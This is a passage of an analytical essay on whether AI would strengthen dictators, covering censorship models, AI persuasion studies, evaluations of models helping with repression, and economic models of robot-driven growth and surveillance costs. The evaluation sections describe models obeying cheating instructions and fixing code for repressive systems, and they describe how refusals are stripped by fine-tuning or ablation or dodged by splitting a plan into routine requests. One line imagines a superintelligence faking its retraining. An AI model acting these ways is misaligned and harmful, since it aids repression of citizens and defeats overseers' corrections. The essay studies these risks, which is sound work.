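Preference falsification, when people hide their real views out of fear, can make every check wrong at once, because an AI that studies these people learns what they pretend to think. The political scientist Eddie Yang tested this on censorship software, as Farrell (2023) describes in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*. Yang used a Chinese social media company's political-sensitivity model to score 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter.

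Such a model learns what dissent looks like from examples, and the more people fear punishment, the fewer sensitive posts they write for it to learn from. In a crisis, people suddenly say what they have been holding back, in words the model has rarely seen. Yang reports in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that the AI became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises, when a regime needs it most.

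More data from the same censored source barely helped the censors' AI, but it improved when posts by Chinese-language users on Twitter, where people could write more freely, were added. This is only a partial remedy because, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out, posts from abroad differ in language and style from those at home, where users keep inventing new puns and euphemisms. Still, the exchange of data between countries favours dictatorships, according to Yang's *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023), because they collect valuable data from democracies, while democracies take in data that repression has distorted.

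Harari once suggested that concentrating information in one place might become a decisive advantage for dictatorships, though he now doubts that AI would fix centralised government. Farrell and two co-authors replied to his original suggestion, arguing that officials will manipulate figures their careers depend on, and that AI trained on bad figures will give bad answers. Yang's results support this argument in the case of specialised censorship models.

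The results probably apply less to a superintelligence. Current language models have learned from a lot of uncensored text and can often work out what a new pun refers to, much as a well-read human censor would. A superintelligence should be very good at recognising written dissent, but it would have much less evidence if people wrote nothing. Farrell notes that authoritarian governments run private opinion polls and petition systems to learn what people think without letting them find out about each other. A chatbot that citizens trusted with their worries might be an even better source, though they might stop confiding in it once the police arrested somebody for what he had typed.

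### Can AI change people's minds?

A ruler who cannot find all of his opponents might try to win them over. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are unusually good at persuasion. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and then rated it again. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

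| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| AI | about 13 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, researched them in advance, and could win up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but their improvement was not statistically significant. Among participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

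The AI seems to have won by saying more. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which partners were making things up. This would help a propaganda ministry, since the facts often don't support its case.

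In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on political behaviour.

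Most of the change wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a median of ten months, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which reported earlier experiments, found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. These results suggest that people's views drift back quickly at first and more slowly later.

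A ruler could repeat the conversations. If each one moved people by 13 points and 40% of the accumulated change survived from month to month, monthly sessions would eventually keep opinion between about 9 and 22 points above where it started. But this assumes the tenth session works as well as the first, which is optimistic because the AI would probably be running out of new arguments.

### Would persuasion work outside the experiment?

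The people in these experiments had volunteered. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested something closer to everyday propaganda in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, but one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

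Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 points. Part of the difference may be that people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so the secret persuader had few chances to persuade them. Velez and his co-authors conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a political argument.

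A dictator could force people to talk to a persuasive AI, for example by making a weekly session a condition of keeping a state job, much as communist governments have required their citizens to attend political study sessions. The 21-point result would then be more relevant than the 1-point result. But people who have to attend may listen less carefully than volunteers, and many would pretend to agree, so the ruler would find it hard to tell whom the AI had persuaded.

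Pan doubts that large effects on voters in experiments would hold in a real election, where every party uses the same tools and people have limited attention. *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), an AFP report in Vanguard, describes such experiments, in which a brief chat moved supporters of Donald Trump almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to ten points. Yet Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) finds no evidence of AI persuasion on this scale outside studies, although any campaign or intelligence agency could try it.

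A dictator faces much less competition for attention than an election campaign does. The ruler can block foreign chatbots and tell domestic companies what theirs may say. Pan and Xu found in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that models developed in China refuse political questions at substantially higher rates than models from elsewhere. Pan warns that if people came to rely on a few models for their knowledge of the world, whoever controlled those models would have a lot of influence. So her doubt about persuasion applies less where the government chooses the models. Familiarity with propaganda might still protect people somewhat. Truex, a political scientist, said that in his unpublished research, Chinese readers of the People's Daily seemed to recognise its bias and allow for it.

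A ruler might not need to change anyone's opinion of the regime. In Kuran's chain of ten people who all detest the regime, an AI that persuaded the second person to stay at home for an afternoon would help the ruler more than one that made all ten slightly less hostile. Roberts says research has not so far shown large effects from tailoring messages to individuals, though tailoring could matter for a few important people. Persuasion would probably help least against the ruler's own generals, who know what the regime is like and could gain a great deal from a coup.

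### Would AI carry out the order?

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared people and language models as subordinates. In one experiment, participants wrote instructions for an agent who would report their ten die rolls. Higher reports earned more money, so some participants told the agent to cheat. In another, the agent declared a participant's earnings for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross.

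Human agents obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. The four language models obeyed about 60% of such instructions in the tax experiment and about 95% in the dice experiment. Warnings made the models obey less often, and the most effective warning was an explicit ban on the particular kind of cheating, placed at the end of the user's instructions. A dictator would write the instructions himself, so he could leave the ban out.

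Delegation also made the people giving the orders less honest. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the dice rolls themselves. When they delegated the reporting to a machine by setting a dial between accuracy and profit, only about 15% chose honesty. The dial let them ask for profit without explicitly telling the machine to lie. Similarly, a minister who would hesitate to order beatings might find it easier to tell an AI system to minimise unrest without asking how.

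The experiments involved small sums and models from 2023 and 2024. The human agents also faced no threats. A soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd risks prison or death, so soldiers may obey much more often than these participants did. The results fit the argument that machines would remove a restraint on rulers, but they can't show how large that restraint is in an army.

A ruler also cares less about the average rate of obedience than about whether enough people obey. If only 30% of his 10,000 troops are willing to shoot, he can send out those 3,000 and keep the rest in barracks. Copies of the same AI model would tend to give the same answer, so his robots might all obey or all refuse. A model that firmly refused could therefore restrain him more than his soldiers' consciences do, as long as he could not replace or retrain it.

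### Do current models refuse to help with repression?

In March 2026, Andy Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five leading models on 138 scenarios, including mass surveillance, disinformation and the targeting of critics. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. For example, GPT-5.4 refused to build a facial-recognition system to identify protest organisers, while DeepSeek agreed to produce a "Civic Responsibility Score" that punished people for joining unauthorised protests.

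Almost all of this resistance disappeared when Hall gave the models routine programming tasks. All five nearly always complied, even though the code made the software's repressive purpose fairly obvious. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. In a rare refusal, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to improve code for identifying and disrupting dissidents. This result may matter most for a working dictatorship, because an engineer who maintains a watch list asks for bug fixes and has no reason to explain whom the list is for.

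AI models did the scoring, and Hall had not yet checked a sample against human judges. Later results suggest the weakness is not permanent. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* reproduces the project website's July 2026 scores for 20 models on 103 new scenarios, including disguised requests. Claude Fable 5 resisted 91% of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro resisted 12%, and Llama 4 Maverick resisted none. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, resisted 90%, so a model's country of origin does not determine how it behaves.

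Refusals can also help a ruler. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, found that models refuse to help people get around rules even when the rules are deeply unjust or come from an illegitimate authority. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found in *An Export We Don’t Want* that commercial models refused 34% of requests for critical material about countries that punish criticism of the authorities, but only 14% of those about countries that allow it. The researchers sent the requests from an Australian internet address, so users outside a dictator's territory could meet the same refusals.

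### What a refusal is worth

All of these tests used the models as a customer would, so, as Hall acknowledges, they cannot show what someone who controls a model could make it do. A government that trains its own model can choose which requests the model refuses, and the Chinese models that avoid political questions show that a state can also impose its choices on private companies.

A government that cannot train a leading model can adapt an open-weight one, whose internal numerical settings anyone can download. It can fine-tune the model, training it further on examples of the behaviour it wants, or use ablation, finding and disabling the parts that produce refusals. Pan considers open weights good news for Chinese citizens, who can use these methods to remove some of the political censorship. But a security service can use the same methods to stop a model refusing to help with repression,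 and it probably has more computing power and engineers than the citizens do. Retraining would be less reliable on a misaligned superintelligence, which might only pretend to have changed.

Refusals are a more serious obstacle for a dictator who rents a closed model from a foreign company. He cannot retrain it freely, and the company can tighten the rules on its use. Pan adds that the Chinese government or American companies could cut off other governments' access. He could adapt an open-weight model instead, but it might be less capable than the rented one.

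A dictator would probably want his army's AI to refuse to help a colonel plan a coup, and to report the colonel. But the AI would first have to recognise the plot. Hall's programming tests suggest that a colonel who split the plan into routine requests about fuel, radio codes and duty rosters might get a good deal of help.

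## Economic models: how far energy, materials and machines hold back a state with superintelligence

Software in a data centre can look for dissidents, argue with citizens, and obey or refuse an order, but a ruler who wants to bomb an airfield also needs missiles and fuel. Economists have models of what happens when one input to production becomes abundant and another stays scarce. These models are easiest to follow for a country that doesn't trade with others, so we assume for now that the dictator has to make everything at home.

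### What abundant thinking adds on its own

A simple model divides the inputs to production into two kinds that matter equally: thinking, which covers design, planning and management, and physical capital, meaning machines, buildings and power stations. A bottleneck is an input so scarce and hard to replace that adding more of everything else barely raises output. In Penn Today, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording gave the example of restacking a pile of books. A cleverer person could do it faster, but only as fast as her hands can move.

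How tight the bottleneck is depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can take the place of the other. More exactly, it is the percentage by which producers shift the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If T is thinking, K is physical capital, s is the elasticity, and everything starts at 1, output is

Y = (½·T^r + ½·K^r)^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

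When s is 1, this becomes the square root of T times K, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function, and 100 times more thinking gives 10 times the output. When s is 0.5, output is 2/(1/T + 1/K). As T grows without limit, 1/T approaches zero and output approaches 2. If a ruler's factories make 1,000 missiles a year, a hundredfold increase in thinking would raise that to 10,000 with an elasticity of 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, they could never make more than 2,000, however capable the AI.

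| Elasticity | Output with 100 times more thinking | Output with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 10 | no limit |

When the elasticity s is below 1, the ceiling is 2^(s/(1 − s)). This rises very steeply as s approaches 1, so small errors in measuring s can change the ceiling a great deal.

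### How well economists know the elasticity

Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 once they corrected for problems in the studies' methods and for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish some results more readily than others. In the table, lowering the elasticity from 0.9 to 0.3 cuts the ceiling on output from 512 times the original level to 1.3 times.

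None of these studies measured the elasticity between thinking and physical capital, and Kording and Marinescu (2025) acknowledge in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* that nobody has measured it directly. They use a figure of 0.6 from American manufacturing, reasoning that labour resembles thinking and capital resembles the physical input. But manufacturing labour such as welding is mostly physical. The data also come from modest changes in wages and machinery, so we can infer little from them about a country whose supply of expert thinking grows a thousandfold.

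Even where the data are closer to the question, the answer can depend on the economic model. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from 2014 to 2024 to study how far researchers can replace computing power at four leading AI companies. Researchers and computing power are substitutes in their basic model, but complements in a version that accounts for the growing size of the most advanced AI models. In that version, a shortage of computing power would hold the researchers back.

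Computers offer some evidence that bottlenecks are real. Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share would have risen. Kording and Marinescu add that information technology contributed at most about one percentage point to yearly growth, even at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s.

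Jones and Tonetti also work out what would happen if AI did all cognitive work with infinite productivity. They put cognitive work at a third of the economy. Output would rise by a little under a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3, and by half at 0.5. This assumes that nothing else changes, for example that the lawyers and accountants who lose their jobs don't move into construction.

An economy can also escape a bottleneck by changing how it makes things. Before the Industrial Revolution, Britain depended on land for food, timber and animal feed. *Explosive growth from substitution* describes research on the period after 1750, when population, wages and the capital stock all grew quickly. Land should have become very expensive, but rents hardly rose, probably because coal and steam power had replaced much of what land had supplied. An economist who had measured the elasticity in 1740 would have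 badly underestimated how much the country could grow. A superintelligence might find similar ways round a shortage, although Britain took decades to make the change even with its own coal.

An AI workforce in data centres that is limited to existing factories seems most likely to increase output by between a third and a few times the original level. That would be a large gain for an economy, but not enough to make a middling power dominant.

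### Robots that build robots

The ceilings in the table apply only while physical capital stays fixed. If a country doubles both inputs, it doubles its output, whatever the elasticity. With unlimited thinking and an elasticity of 0.5, output is always twice the physical capital, so output grows as fast as the ruler can add capital. That depends mainly on how quickly machines can make more machines.

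In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to come in three stages, starting with people who work under AI direction. They describe the paper as a rough research note. A worker wearing a camera and an earpiece could get constant advice from an AI that had watched thousands of others do the same job. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better workers would double physical output, better-run firms would triple it, and office staff who moved to manual work could double it again. They round the combined effect to about ten times the original output.

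A dictator could order clerks into factories more easily than an elected government could. But during this stage he would depend on manual workers more than ever, and they could still strike, steal or work slowly.

In the next stage, robots do all the physical work in factories, including making more robots. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how quickly these factories and robots could double in number. First, American manufacturers produce value equal to about half of their physical capital each year, which suggests a doubling time of about two years, or less if the factories run day and night. Second, a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months. But new factories cost far more than renting space in old ones, and they take longer than a few weeks to build. Together, the two methods suggest a doubling time of roughly a year.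 The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

Growth would then accelerate if experience in making robots lowered their cost, as it has for many other products. Davidson and Hadshar think the growth rate would double after the number of robots had doubled between one and five times. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The number of robots would multiply eightfold in three years, eightfold again in the next year and a half, and eightfold again in the nine months after that. There would be 512 times as many robots after just over five years, compared with about 38 times as many if the number had kept doubling once a year.

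The last stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build almost anything that physics allows. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the limit on how fast robots could multiply is days or weeks, but they base this only on comparisons with animals. A fruit fly population can double in days and a rat population in about six weeks. This is much weaker evidence than the factory figures, because animals only reproduce themselves, while robots would also have to make other machines, such as lathes. The case for rapid growth doesn't depend on it, since an economy that doubled every year would be about a thousand times larger after a decade.

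### Calculating how fast factories could copy themselves

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, makes the most careful estimate of the factory stage in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He starts with American input-output tables, which record what each of 398 sectors buys from the others. To make a dollar's worth of aluminium, for example, a smelter needs certain amounts of electricity, ore and machining.

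Binder then adds the buildings and equipment that each sector needs for a dollar of yearly output, and the rate at which they wear out. He removes human workers from the calculation and assumes that the economy reinvests everything it makes. Finally he looks for the mix of sectors that can expand together at the highest steady rate, a problem that the mathematician John von Neumann solved in the 1930s. In symbols,

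x = A·x + D·x + g·C·x

Here x is the list of sector outputs. A·x is what the sectors use up in production, D·x replaces what wears out, and g·C·x is the new capital needed to grow at rate g.

For example, in an invented economy with only one product, $50 of every $100 of output goes back into production as materials and $8 replaces worn-out machines, which leaves $42. If it takes $70 of machinery to produce $100 a year, spending the $42 on new machinery adds 60% to the stock in a year. At that rate, compounded continuously, the economy doubles in about 14 months.

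With the real tables and free labour, Binder gets a rate of 61% and a doubling time of 1.1 years. He then adds costs one at a time, starting with robots at $30,000 each and the computers to run them.

| Added to the calculation | Doubling time, factories on present hours | Doubling time, factories staffed day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
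| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Delays in building and installation | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as he assumes, the doubling time on present hours is only 2.1 years before the later items are included. Most of the growth comes from reinvestment. Today a country that doubled its factories would have nobody to staff the new ones, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace what has worn out.

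These speeds are for an economy that already has the ideal mix of industries, which no country has. Machinery makes up about 1% of American output but would need to make up 17%. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how long the change would take if living standards did not fall. Energy, the slowest essential industry to expand, would take about four years to double its output, two more to double it again, and another year and a half for the third doubling. The explosion would therefore start slowly, and a ruler could not count on overwhelming his neighbours within two years of automating his economy.

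Binder assumes that AI can do every job in these industries but invents nothing. This is a cautious assumption for a superintelligence, which would surely improve the methods. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds higher growth from redesigning production for cheap labour alone, for instance by building factories without the features that exist for workers' comfort.

In other respects the calculation is optimistic. A table with 398 sectors treats all of a sector's products as one, so it does not capture the delay when a factory has to wait for a single specialised machine that only a few engineers know how to make. Binder gets similar results for other rich countries, but many dictatorships lack whole sectors that appear in the American tables. A ruler without machine-tool makers or chip plants would first have to build up those industries or import their products.

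### Ore, oil and building time

Minerals are a minor obstacle. As miners exhaust the best deposits, they have to dig up more rock for each tonne of metal. Binder estimates that over the first several doublings, mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc would take two to three times as much equipment per tonne, and mining iron about one and a half times as much. Together, these increases lower the growth rate only from 79% to about 77%, because mining is a small part of the economy. Aluminium could also replace copper in most wiring. However, the estimate assumes access to every ore, which few countries have within their own borders.

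Oil is a more serious problem. The world has already extracted about half of the oil it can recover, and building an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. Coal would last far longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. A dictator in a hurry might be more willing than an elected government to burn it anyway.

A country could run on electricity instead. Binder calculates that growth would be 45% a year with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, and 50% with nuclear power, compared with 79% on fossil fuels. The doubling time would be about a year and a half instead of less than a year. Four hours of storage would not power a grid through a long winter night, so the true solar figure is probably lower. Even so, expensive energy delays this growth but doesn't prevent it.

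Construction time matters about as much. While a two-year project tied up materials, the economy would more than double. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. Because materials arrive gradually, Binder counts their average wait as about half the construction time. An average wait of one year for buildings would cut growth from 79% to 60%, and a wait of two years would cut it to 49%.

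All of these obstacles lengthen the doubling time by months. Growth would fall to the rate most economists expect only if something prevented the machines from doing the work at all.

### Permission and customers

Safety rules, planning laws and unions might keep robots out of many industries for years. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) argues that some government will always allow them. If one American state bans the robots, the factories will move to another, and if the United States does without them, China will gain a much larger industrial base.

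This objection is weakest for a dictator, who can clear a village for a power station without a public inquiry. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast episode, considers whether authoritarian regimes might lose the race to build advanced AI but win the race to industrial dominance for such reasons. But a dictator often rewards his supporters with monopolies, and the owner of a cement monopoly won't welcome robots that make cement for almost nothing. The ruler would have to buy him off or fight him. The ruler could also waste the robots' work by building more useless steelworks because frightened officials told him the first one was a success.

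Households without wages could not buy so much steel and machinery, but the ruler could order drones, bunkers and more factories himself. Weak household demand would therefore limit how rich his people become without limiting how many weapons he can make. Stalin similarly built up heavy industry in the 1930s while consumer goods stayed scarce.

The dictator would probably still let people consume something, to keep them quiet or because he wanted to. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, and so would the goods left over for people.

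A few tasks might also resist automation. Binder answers that workers who lose their other jobs could do them. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers. Those workers would have the same leverage over the ruler as the mechanics of a mostly automated army.

### Economists who expect ordinary growth

Most economists expect much slower growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026, and their typical forecast was that the American economy would grow by about 2.5% a year. They gave a scenario of rapid AI progress a 14% chance of arriving by 2030. In that scenario they expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050 (with an 80% range from 1% to 7%), a rate that doubles an economy in about 20 years.

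Their reasons were that earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity, that power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build, that energy and chips are in short supply, and that no developed economy has ever kept up double-digit growth.

Binder argues that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation won't happen. That isn't quite fair to the economists in this survey, who accepted something close to Binder's premise and still predicted 3.5% growth. Their rapid scenario included robots able to do every task in an automated factory. Perhaps they thought that few such robots would exist by then, or that people would choose not to use them. They may also have been extrapolating from a past in which nobody could manufacture workers, in which case their forecast is weak evidence about a future where somebody can.

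They were also predicting GDP, which values output at market prices. Binder refuses to convert his results into GDP because prices would collapse as goods became plentiful. If a country made ten times as many drones at a tenth of the price, it would spend the same amount on them, but a dictator's power abroad depends on the number of drones.

Jones and Tonetti use a detailed model to explain why growth might speed up slowly. They treat the economy as a set of interdependent tasks in which the least productive tasks limit total output. Machines improve quickly while people hardly improve, so growth rises as machines take over more tasks, but the tasks people still do limit how fast it rises. If automation continues at the pace of past decades, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be if growth stayed steady.

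In their fast version, the whole economy improves as quickly as the computer industry has. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. If machines can eventually do every task, incomes become infinite shortly before 2060, which in practice means the model stops applying. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, on the view that automation will come sooner than Jones allows.

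Despite their different numbers, the two camps agree that explosive growth depends on near-complete automation. Jones and Tonetti get it once the last human task disappears, and Binder gets none before machines can do nearly everything in heavy industry. They disagree mainly about when that will happen. The past pace of automation seems a poor guide to the pace once a superintelligence designs the robots. But the timing matters to a dictator who is already 65, because he could benefit from explosive growth within a few years but probably wouldn't live to see it start in 2060.

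### What it costs to read everyone's messages

A ruler who only wants to watch his own people doesn't have to wait for any of this. Suppose each person in a country of 100 million writes 1,000 words of messages a day, and an AI reads them for $1 per million words, which is more than companies already charge for many small models. The population would write 36.5 trillion words a year, and reading all of them would cost about $37 million, or 37 cents a person.

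The assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the AI also read transcripts of phone calls, it might have to read 10,000 words per person each day. If the model also cost ten times as much per word, the bill would be about $3.7 billion. The ruler could reduce it by having a cheap model read everything and a better one recheck the 1% of people flagged. Kording and Marinescu report that the price of using AI for a given task halves about every six months. At that pace, the $3.7 billion would fall to under $4 million in five years.

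For comparison, the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 and well over 100,000 unofficial informers, in a country of about 16 million. At the same ratio, the imaginary country would need 570,000 full-time staff. At $20,000 a year each, they would cost $11 billion a year, not including payments to informers. They still couldn't read everything. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words a day, so the written messages alone would need more than 830,000 people reading every day of the year.

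The hardware is modest too, even on cautious assumptions. Suppose an AI needs as much computing power as a human brain to read at human speed. On Binder's central estimate of the brain's computing power, the job would take about 9,300 servers. Including buildings and cooling, they would cost around $4 billion and draw about 110 megawatts, which a single medium-sized power station could supply. The chips are the difficult part, and a ruler who can't make them has to import them.

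Besides reading, the Stasi's staff followed people, recruited their friends and interrogated them, and the $37 million covers none of that. The ruler would also have to force messaging companies to hand over what people write, or ban the services that encrypt it. Cheap surveillance may not achieve very much either. The Chinese police who bought facial recognition reduced unrest by perhaps a quarter.

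### What it costs to use force

Robots that could replace the police would cost more, but the state could still afford them. One for every 300 people would mean about 333,000 robots. At Binder's assumed price of $30,000 each, they would cost $10 billion, or 1% of the country's yearly output. Humanoid robots currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and at $200,000 each the total would be $67 billion. Nobody yet sells one that can arrest a struggling man. So this part of the ruler's power depends on mass production, which would require only a few large factories, not an industrial explosion.

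| Purchase | Main assumption | Cost | Share of yearly output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI to read written messages | 1,000 words a person each day, $1 per million | $37 million a year | 0.004% |
| Better AI to read messages and calls | 10,000 words a person each day, $10 per million | $3.7 billion a year | 0.4% |
| Secret police on the Stasi's scale | 570,000 staff at $20,000 | $11 billion a year | 1.1% |
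| Robot police | 333,000 robots at $30,000 | $10 billion once | 1% |
| 500 modern fighter jets | $100 million each | $50 billion once | 5% |
| Armed forces to match those of the United States | about $1 trillion a year | $1 trillion a year | 100% |

The cost of reading messages depends on the size of the ruler's population, but the cost of an army depends on which countries he wants to frighten, since a force big enough to scare a small neighbour would not deter a great power. This ruler would have to spend everything his country produces to match American military spending.

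An automated economy could change that. If he spent a quarter of his output on arms, he would need an economy four times as large, which would take about six years on Binder's timetable. In theory, his best plan would be to build factories first and weapons last. But he would be poorly armed for most of that time, and other governments would see the power stations going up.

His rivals would also have to be slow to automate. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. That lead would be decisive between countries of equal size, but the American economy is about 30 times the size of this one. The ruler would need to automate roughly ten years before the United States did to match its production. A lead of two or three years could be enough for a country that is already a great power.

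Some ways of hurting another state require little industry or material. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that the weak links that slow the benefits of AI may speed up its dangers, because damage to one link can stop the whole chain. A dictator who could never outbuild a much richer great power might still threaten it by using AI to break into its banks or a virology laboratory, which would require only some computing time. But such threats would not let him occupy territory or protect his own power stations from retaliation, and the more of his state he had automated, the more weak links he would have to defend.

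## Trade evidence: chips, sanctions and self-sufficiency

The growth estimates so far are for a dictator who produces everything at home, which no ruler does. Imported machine tools and chips could let him start building robots years earlier, but foreign governments can block the sale of anything he imports.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A country with a large enough economy might not need foreigners for long. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could grow until all the others were economically insignificant, without attacking any of them. It would then have what Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Davidson describes the piece as speculative and says he holds its conclusions lightly.

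He uses an equation for growth that keeps speeding up:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

Y₀ is a country's output today, and Y(t) is its output after t years. Growth accelerates because robots build more robots. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, where k is a constant, so an economy three times as large grows three times as fast.

The United States produces about 25% of world output. Suppose it stopped trading, while the countries that produce the other 75% kept trading with one another and so grew as a single economy. If American output grew by 2% a year at first, theirs would grow by 6%. The American share of the world economy would fall to 14% after ten years and below 5% after fifteen. Less than two years later, the equation gives the trading bloc infinite output. In practice, something else, such as the energy supply, would have begun to limit growth by then.

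So a country needs more than half of world output at the start to outgrow everyone else. With 55% and the same value of k, its share would reach 74% after 20 years and 89% after 22. It could also refuse any trade deal that let the others keep up, since it would get ahead even without trade.

Davidson thinks the leader in AI might well produce more than half of world output. Britain's share grew eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would go from about 25% of the total to about 73%. The comparison is weak, because Britain started from almost nothing, took four centuries and never came near half. With the same gain, a dictator whose country produces 1% of world output would reach only 7% or 8%, so the argument applies mainly to a dictator who already rules a great power. China, with about 20%, could reach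 two-thirds. But the United States and its allies together already produce more than half, so they are better placed than the dictatorships to pull ahead.

No country makes everything it needs, and Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade would be expensive. He imagines that when the leader stops trading, every country's output falls to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half of world output. If its economy doubled every year, it would recover its old output in about 19 months, compared with about 45 years at 2.5% annual growth. He thinks the leader would more likely withdraw from trade gradually, so that its economy would grow more slowly for a while but never shrink.

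Assuming that everyone would lose equally favors a small country that leaves the world market. Its former partners can usually find another supplier, but it has to replace all of them. The break could slow its growth as well as lower its output. A country that can't get the chips for its robots has no reason to expect its economy to double in a year.

Davidson is more worried about technological diffusion, the spread of a leader's inventions to others by sale, copying or theft. The leader has to discover things from scratch, while its rivals can take apart an imported robot or train their models on the answers of the leader's AI. Much of the spread would happen through ordinary business. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to sell their services to, say, German manufacturers. German workers would then build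 the new robots in Germany, where the next generation of robots would also start out.

The spread of technology would help rivals less if the leader advanced faster than they could copy. Suppose a rival needs two years to copy a new robot. If one new generation appears in that time, the copy is one generation behind, but if ten appear, it is ten behind. Rivals with good AI of their own would copy faster, so how far they fell behind would depend on whether their AI was months behind the leader's or they had none at all. Davidson says this is the part of his argument he is least sure about.

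A government that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to forbid many profitable sales. He thinks a small group that had seized power in a coup might do this more readily than a democracy, where companies would fight the ban and many voters would dislike becoming poorer to shut out other free countries. A coup government might care more about dominance than prosperity, and it could block each sale if obedient AI ran the ministries and much of the economy. An established dictator might find this harder while he still had to reward supporters with import licences.

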